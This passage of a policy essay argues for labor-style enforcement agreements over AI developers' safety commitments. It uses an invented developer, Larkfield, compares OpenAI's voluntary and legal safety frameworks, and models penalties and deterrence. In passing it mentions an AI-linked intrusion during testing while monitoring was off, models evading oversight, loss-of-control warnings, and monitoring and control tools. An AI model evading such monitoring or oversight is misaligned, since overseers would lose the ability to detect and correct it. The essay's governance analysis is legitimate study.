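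Publication delays need a similar exception. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outside evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the evaluator should still tell the authority about a suspected breach immediately. Otherwise the developer would get an informal cure period before the official one started.

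The job would also be easier than these evaluators' current work. An evaluator with access to the logs could confirm in an afternoon that six tests had run on the right version, whereas judging whether a model might deceive its developer is an unsolved research problem.

### A worked case

Larkfield is an invented frontier developer, and everything about its case is invented except the maximum penalties under SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law.

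Larkfield's safety framework requires six tests on the final version of each model. In March 2027 it releases a model, and California's attorney general alleges that Larkfield skipped two of them. The draft complaint lists two violations of SB 53, with penalties of up to $2 million in total. It also alleges that Larkfield told 40,000 business customers that every model passes all six tests. If a court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be 40,000 × $2,500, or $100 million.

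On June 1, Larkfield signs a two-year informal agreement without admitting anything. It agrees to run the two missing tests within 30 days. For each later model, it will complete all six tests and file the results before release. It will also let an outside evaluator inspect its records. Larkfield pays $10,000 a day for late documents. Releasing a model without a required test is a serious breach, and after notice Larkfield has 48 hours to withdraw the model and 14 days to run the test. The agreement pauses the time limits on the original claims until June 2030.

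On January 10, 2028, Larkfield releases a new model and files results for only five of the six tests. The next step depends on why the sixth result is missing.

Suppose Larkfield's lapse is trivial. It ran the test on time and the model passed, but someone left the results out of the file. The evaluator spots the omission, the attorney general sends a notice, and Larkfield files the results on January 19. It pays $90,000 for the nine-day delay, and the original claims stay suspended.

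**A corrected lapse.** Larkfield ran the test on an earlier version of the model and mistakenly thought that was enough. The evaluator finds the error on January 12, and the attorney general gives notice the same day. Larkfield withdraws the model on January 14 and finishes the test on January 22. The model passes and goes back on sale. The claims stay suspended, but the agreement runs for an extra six months, and another serious breach would move Larkfield to the formal tier.

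In a serious breach, Larkfield's managers know that the test has not been run, but they release the model to meet a launch date and sign a statement that all six tests are complete. Sixty days later, an employee tells the attorney general. When Larkfield finally runs the test, it shows that the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

This breach was deliberate, so Larkfield gets no cure period. The attorney general files the 2027 complaint, and Larkfield can dispute only whether it broke the agreement and how much it should pay. The court could impose up to $102 million for the original violations, though it might choose far less. The attorney general could also bring new SB 53 claims, worth up to $2 million, for the missing test and the false statement, and ask the court to order Larkfield to withdraw the model.

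Almost all of this threat comes from what Larkfield told its customers. If it had never mentioned the tests to them, the suspended claim would have been worth at most $2 million, less than many developers would earn from releasing a model a few days early.

Suppose Larkfield had a history of violations, so the attorney general insisted on a court order in June 2027 instead. The order permanently settles the original claims and requires the same six tests. California's ordinary fine for contempt of court is only $1,000, so the order sets its own penalties of $10,000 a day for late documents and $500,000 for each day a model is available without a required test.

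| What Larkfield did | Under the informal agreement | Under the court order |
|---|---|---|
| Left the results out of the file for nine days | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Tested the wrong version, then withdrew the model after four days | Six more months under the agreement | $2 million |
| Knowingly skipped the test and hid it for 60 days | Up to $102 million for the original violations | $30 million |

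The order is harsher than the informal agreement on an honest mistake, though a deliberate breach may cost the developer less under the order. But the $30 million is far more predictable than the result of a revived claim. The attorney general has to prove only that the model was available for 60 days without the test, and can ask the same court to take the model off the market. The order also still applies in 2031, when the informal agreement and the claims behind it would have expired.

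## Would enforceable promises be weaker promises?

A developer that risks a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Larkfield, the invented developer, could have avoided most of its trouble by leaving the two skipped tests out of its framework. Real developers have the same option, because SB 53 lets them decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A labor-style agreement could therefore leave the public with weaker commitments than the voluntary ones it replaced. OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence for this worry.

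### OpenAI's voluntary framework and its legal one

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary. OpenAI names the other, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), as its framework under SB 53, so California can fine the company for not following it. That document also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Which is stricter |
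|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Governance |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Governance, on paper |
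| Most dangerous capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Preparedness |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new AI agents | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight | Preparedness |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks a model needs it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Preparedness, slightly |
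| A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, under certain conditions | No such exception | Governance |
| Changes to the framework | No deadline for publishing them | Material changes and reasons published within 30 days | Governance |

The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is weaker than the Preparedness Framework on the points that would restrain OpenAI most. Both describe the highest level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at that level triggers a halt to development under the Preparedness Framework, but the Frontier Governance Framework places it in "Tier 3" and states no consequence for development. OpenAI also writes that it may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable.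 A prosecutor could argue that this implies a halt when the risk is too high, but OpenAI never expressly promises one.

The new framework also has no equivalent of the rule behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. That rule, in the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI published the new framework less than four months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the rule. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to avoid another such accusation, but the Midas Project could hardly make the same one under the new framework.

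Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework "watered-down". That is fair for the halt and for internal models, but it overlooks the places where the framework is stricter. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The new framework covers manipulation again because the EU code requires signatories to consider it. The commitment is weak, though, since OpenAI has set no danger levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

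The legal framework tends to be stronger where the law specifies what a developer must do than where it leaves the choice to OpenAI. SB 53 itself sets the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion and the 30-day deadline, but it doesn't require a developer to halt development.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new document covered specific legal duties. According to the new framework, the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science and reflect changing practice, so it may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the two documents separate is reasonable up to a point, because a company that could be fined over every safety practice it described might stop trying new ones or stop describing them. But the promise to halt development is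 not really an experiment. OpenAI made it publicly in 2025 and left it out of the document that California can enforce.

### What the voluntary promise was worth

OpenAI's model Astra soon tested the promise to halt. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level. It released Astra two days later with protections it described as significantly stronger in its *Safety overview* (2026).

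The promise probably had some effect, since OpenAI paused work. But the company decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough to resume. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards instead of following a standard it had published in advance. The Preparedness Framework made this easy because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. For this reason, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

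A narrower promise that a court could enforce might therefore protect the public better than OpenAI's broader one. But a labor-style agreement would be a poor trade if it contained only what OpenAI was willing to put in its legal framework.

### How employers reacted to default clauses

Employers raised a similar objection when the NLRB began requiring default clauses in 2011. In 2014, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that many employers had decided to defend themselves at a hearing instead of signing. A hearing often took only a day or two, and even an employer that lost would not be bound by a default clause.

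The firm mainly complained that the clause had no time limit and that a Regional Director decided whether a later charge had enough merit to trigger it. In some notices, employers also promised not to do "anything" to interfere with employees' rights, so almost any later violation could count as a breach. In a later article, Ogletree Deakins described two cases in which the Regional Director insisted on a default clause, but judges approved settlements without one.

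Few employers seem to have refused to settle altogether. The NLRB's settlement rate averaged 98.5% in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, when the clause was largely optional, and 96.1% in the next three years, when regions were again supposed to use it. However, most of these settlements were private agreements, which the clause does not cover, and some employers may have settled privately to avoid it. Ogletree Deakins's account doesn't resolve the question either, because the firm represents employers and gives no count of those that chose a hearing.

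An AI developer accused of breaking the law could also fight the case. It has far more money for lawyers than most employers, but it has more to lose in a trial. The state could demand its internal messages and test records, and its rivals and customers might see some of them. The developer therefore has a stronger reason to settle, even on terms it dislikes, than an employer facing a two-day hearing.

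### Minimum terms and benefits for signing

An authority can limit weak promises by setting minimum terms. It could refuse to sign any agreement that left out a rule for halting development, coverage of internal models, or outside testing. The NLRB similarly limits how little money its regional offices can accept in a settlement without permission.

A developer could reject these terms, but the authority would then pursue its original claim. If the authority has no claim, only legislation can impose a minimum. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on the state laws, an approach Khan calls "reverse federalism". That would extend the existing minimum to the whole country, but a national version of SB 53 still would not require developers to halt development. If it overrode state law, California could not add that requirement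 later.

Developers may also treat a minimum as all they have to do. OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework "to meet the baseline legal requirements", and the framework does little more. An authority that wants more should offer something in return, such as a smaller penalty for the original violation or a shorter agreement. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on Anthropic's revised policy, suggests that government buyers could require evidence of safety before they buy a model. A developer that promised more could then sell to more agencies, and would lose that advantage if it broke its promises.

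The benefit should not include protection from lawsuits by people the developer harms, since those people never agreed to the bargain. A developer should also remain free to publish goals that go beyond the agreement, as long as it makes clear which of its commitments are binding. This freedom would address OpenAI's legitimate concern about turning every new practice into a legal duty.

### When does breaking a promise pay?

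If a developer cares only about money, it gains by breaking a promise when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the chance that an authority detects the breach and penalizes it, and F is the penalty. If a breach would earn $10 million and there is a 50% chance of a $15 million fine, the expected cost is only $7.5 million, so the breach pays.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so a developer of this size would take in SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. With a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the expected fine would equal about two minutes of revenue.

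One in four is a rough guess based on Claypool's figures on deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, which include seven breaches that prosecutors acted on and 21 apparent ones that they let go. The true chance that prosecutors act on a breach is probably lower, because the figures leave out breaches that never came to light.

To compare larger penalties, suppose this developer skips a test and releases a model one week early, and the model increases its revenue by 5%. One week's revenue is about $1.3 billion, so the gain is about $65 million.

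| Penalty | Maximum cost to the developer | Expected cost if p is one in four | Chance of a penalty needed to make the breach unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | $250,000 | Impossible, as the gain is 65 times the fine |
| Larkfield's revived claims | $102 million | $25.5 million | 64% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $2.04 billion | $510 million | 3% |
| Withdrawal of the model for eight weeks | $520 million | $130 million | 12.5% |

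The fine based on turnover looks strongest, but the EU calculates it from the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, which would limit the fine to $168 million, and the chance of a penalty would then have to be about 39%.

The penalty from a halted release grows with the model's sales. If a developer gains one week of extra sales by breaking a commitment and risks losing eight, a one-in-eight chance of a halt is enough to offset the gain, whatever the model earns. The authority therefore doesn't have to estimate how much money the developer gained, which is hard to do from outside.

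A developer can also profit from breaking a commitment by saving money on safeguards. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face intrusion adds about 20% to computing use. A developer that spent $100 million on computing for a set of experiments would save about $20 million by leaving such monitoring off, so a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be imposed.

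These calculations leave a lot out. Revenue overstates the gain because it costs money to run a model for customers, but reaching the market before a rival may be worth much more than a week of sales. A developer also risks its reputation, and some of its employees might resign. The chance of a penalty may also fall as the penalty rises, because authorities hesitate to use drastic sanctions and companies fight them harder. Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, without this drawback, so giving an outside evaluator access to the records may deter more than multiplying the penalty by ten.

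### Harms that no remedy can repair

Delay is a more serious problem for AI safety commitments than for NLRB cases. In fiscal 2023, an NLRB case that went to a judge took about 15 months on average, not counting the hearing or any review by the Board. The delay hurts a fired worker, but the employer can still pay the lost wages and offer the job back.

Nobody can take back a pathogen that a model helped to create. The Preparedness Framework gives priority to this kind of harm, fully tracking a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. In its lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Attorney General Bonta filed the suit less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which is fast for a case of this size,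 but OpenAI had released Astra in the meantime.

The usual legal remedy for delay is a temporary injunction. The NLRB can ask a federal court for one after issuing a complaint. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*, the NLRB has had to meet the ordinary test for an injunction. Among other things, it must show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction.

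California's courts are more favorable to the government. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that if a law authorizes an injunction and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law expressly authorizes injunctions, which is another reason to include a consumer law claim in the agreement.

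To get even a fast injunction, the authority must know about the danger beforehand and convince a judge who may have little technical knowledge. A release condition avoids both problems because the developer agrees not to release a model until an outside evaluator certifies that the required tests are complete. If the developer releases the model anyway, the missing certificate proves the breach, and the authority has a much simpler case for an injunction.

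Release conditions are essential for a model whose weights anyone can download. Thousands of people may have copies within hours, so the developer can't withdraw the model, and even a 48-hour deadline for withdrawal would be useless.

Because the Hugging Face intrusion happened during testing, an agreement would also need conditions for starting a dangerous experiment. A developer might have to confirm that its monitoring is running before it tests how well a model can hack. OpenAI's monitoring was not running in that case. Developers already have some of the tools for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers isolated test environments and monitoring from training onward. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that the company announced on November 9.

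Under these conditions, a slow evaluator could delay a model that helps doctors or defends computer networks, so the agreement should set a deadline for each review. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the dispute should go to a judge, and the release should not be allowed automatically. The conditions also depend on the quality of the tests. Both of OpenAI's frameworks treat a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. A certificate can therefore show that the developer kept its promise without guaranteeing that the model is safe.

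### When the authority can't be trusted to act fairly

A labor-style agreement depends on the enforcing authority as much as on the developer. An NLRB Regional Director may revive a case but does not have to. Policies can also change with an election, as the NLRB's instructions on default clauses have done several times since 2011. A developer that expects a friendlier official next year might break a promise now, or delay its answers until then.

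An authority can also use its power for purposes unrelated to the agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much leverage a government can have over a developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

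Courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

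The government has a reasonable interest in not depending on a supplier that might restrict its product during a conflict. But from Anthropic's point of view, the government punished it for insisting on a safety limit. A federal agency that held a suspended claim against the company could threaten to revive the claim during such a dispute. The threat would be much more credible if the agreement let the agency decide for itself whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

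This is a good reason to give the claim to an official who doesn't buy the developer's products, and to limit revival to breaches listed in the agreement. It is also a reason to involve a court from the start.

### Court supervision and the right to complain

Federal antitrust law is one model of court supervision. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement and allow 60 days for public comments. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Judges rarely reject one, but the government has to explain its choices publicly.

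A judge supervising an AI agreement would need more power than Judge O'Connor had in the Boeing case, where he criticized the new deal but felt bound to dismiss the charge. The judge could approve changes to the promises, decide disputes about breaches, and require the authority to give written reasons if it ignored a serious breach. Courts are very reluctant to order a prosecutor to bring a case, so the judge may be able to demand only reasons. This supervision would make the informal tier slower and less private. As a compromise, routine changes could stay out of court, and the judge could review only the original agreement, any decision to revive the claim, and any decision to end the agreement early.

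Other people should also be able to ask for enforcement. The NLRB has to answer a worker who appeals a settlement, but critics of AI developers have no equivalent right. The coalition that includes the Economic Security Project asked Bonta to examine whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments, but the memorandum does not require him to reply.

An agreement could let employees, customers and companies harmed by a model file a complaint with evidence of a breach. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project could have the same right. The authority would have 30 days to accept the complaint or explain why not, and the complainant could ask the supervising judge to review the explanation. With this right, Hugging Face could have demanded an answer about OpenAI's missing monitoring without waiting for the state to investigate.

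Rivals and campaigners might file weak complaints to harass a developer. Ogletree Deakins argued that default clauses similarly encouraged unions and employees to file more charges in the hope that something "will stick". The agreement could reduce this risk by letting the authority quickly dismiss complaints that lack evidence, and by leaving the authority and the judge to decide whether to revive the claim.
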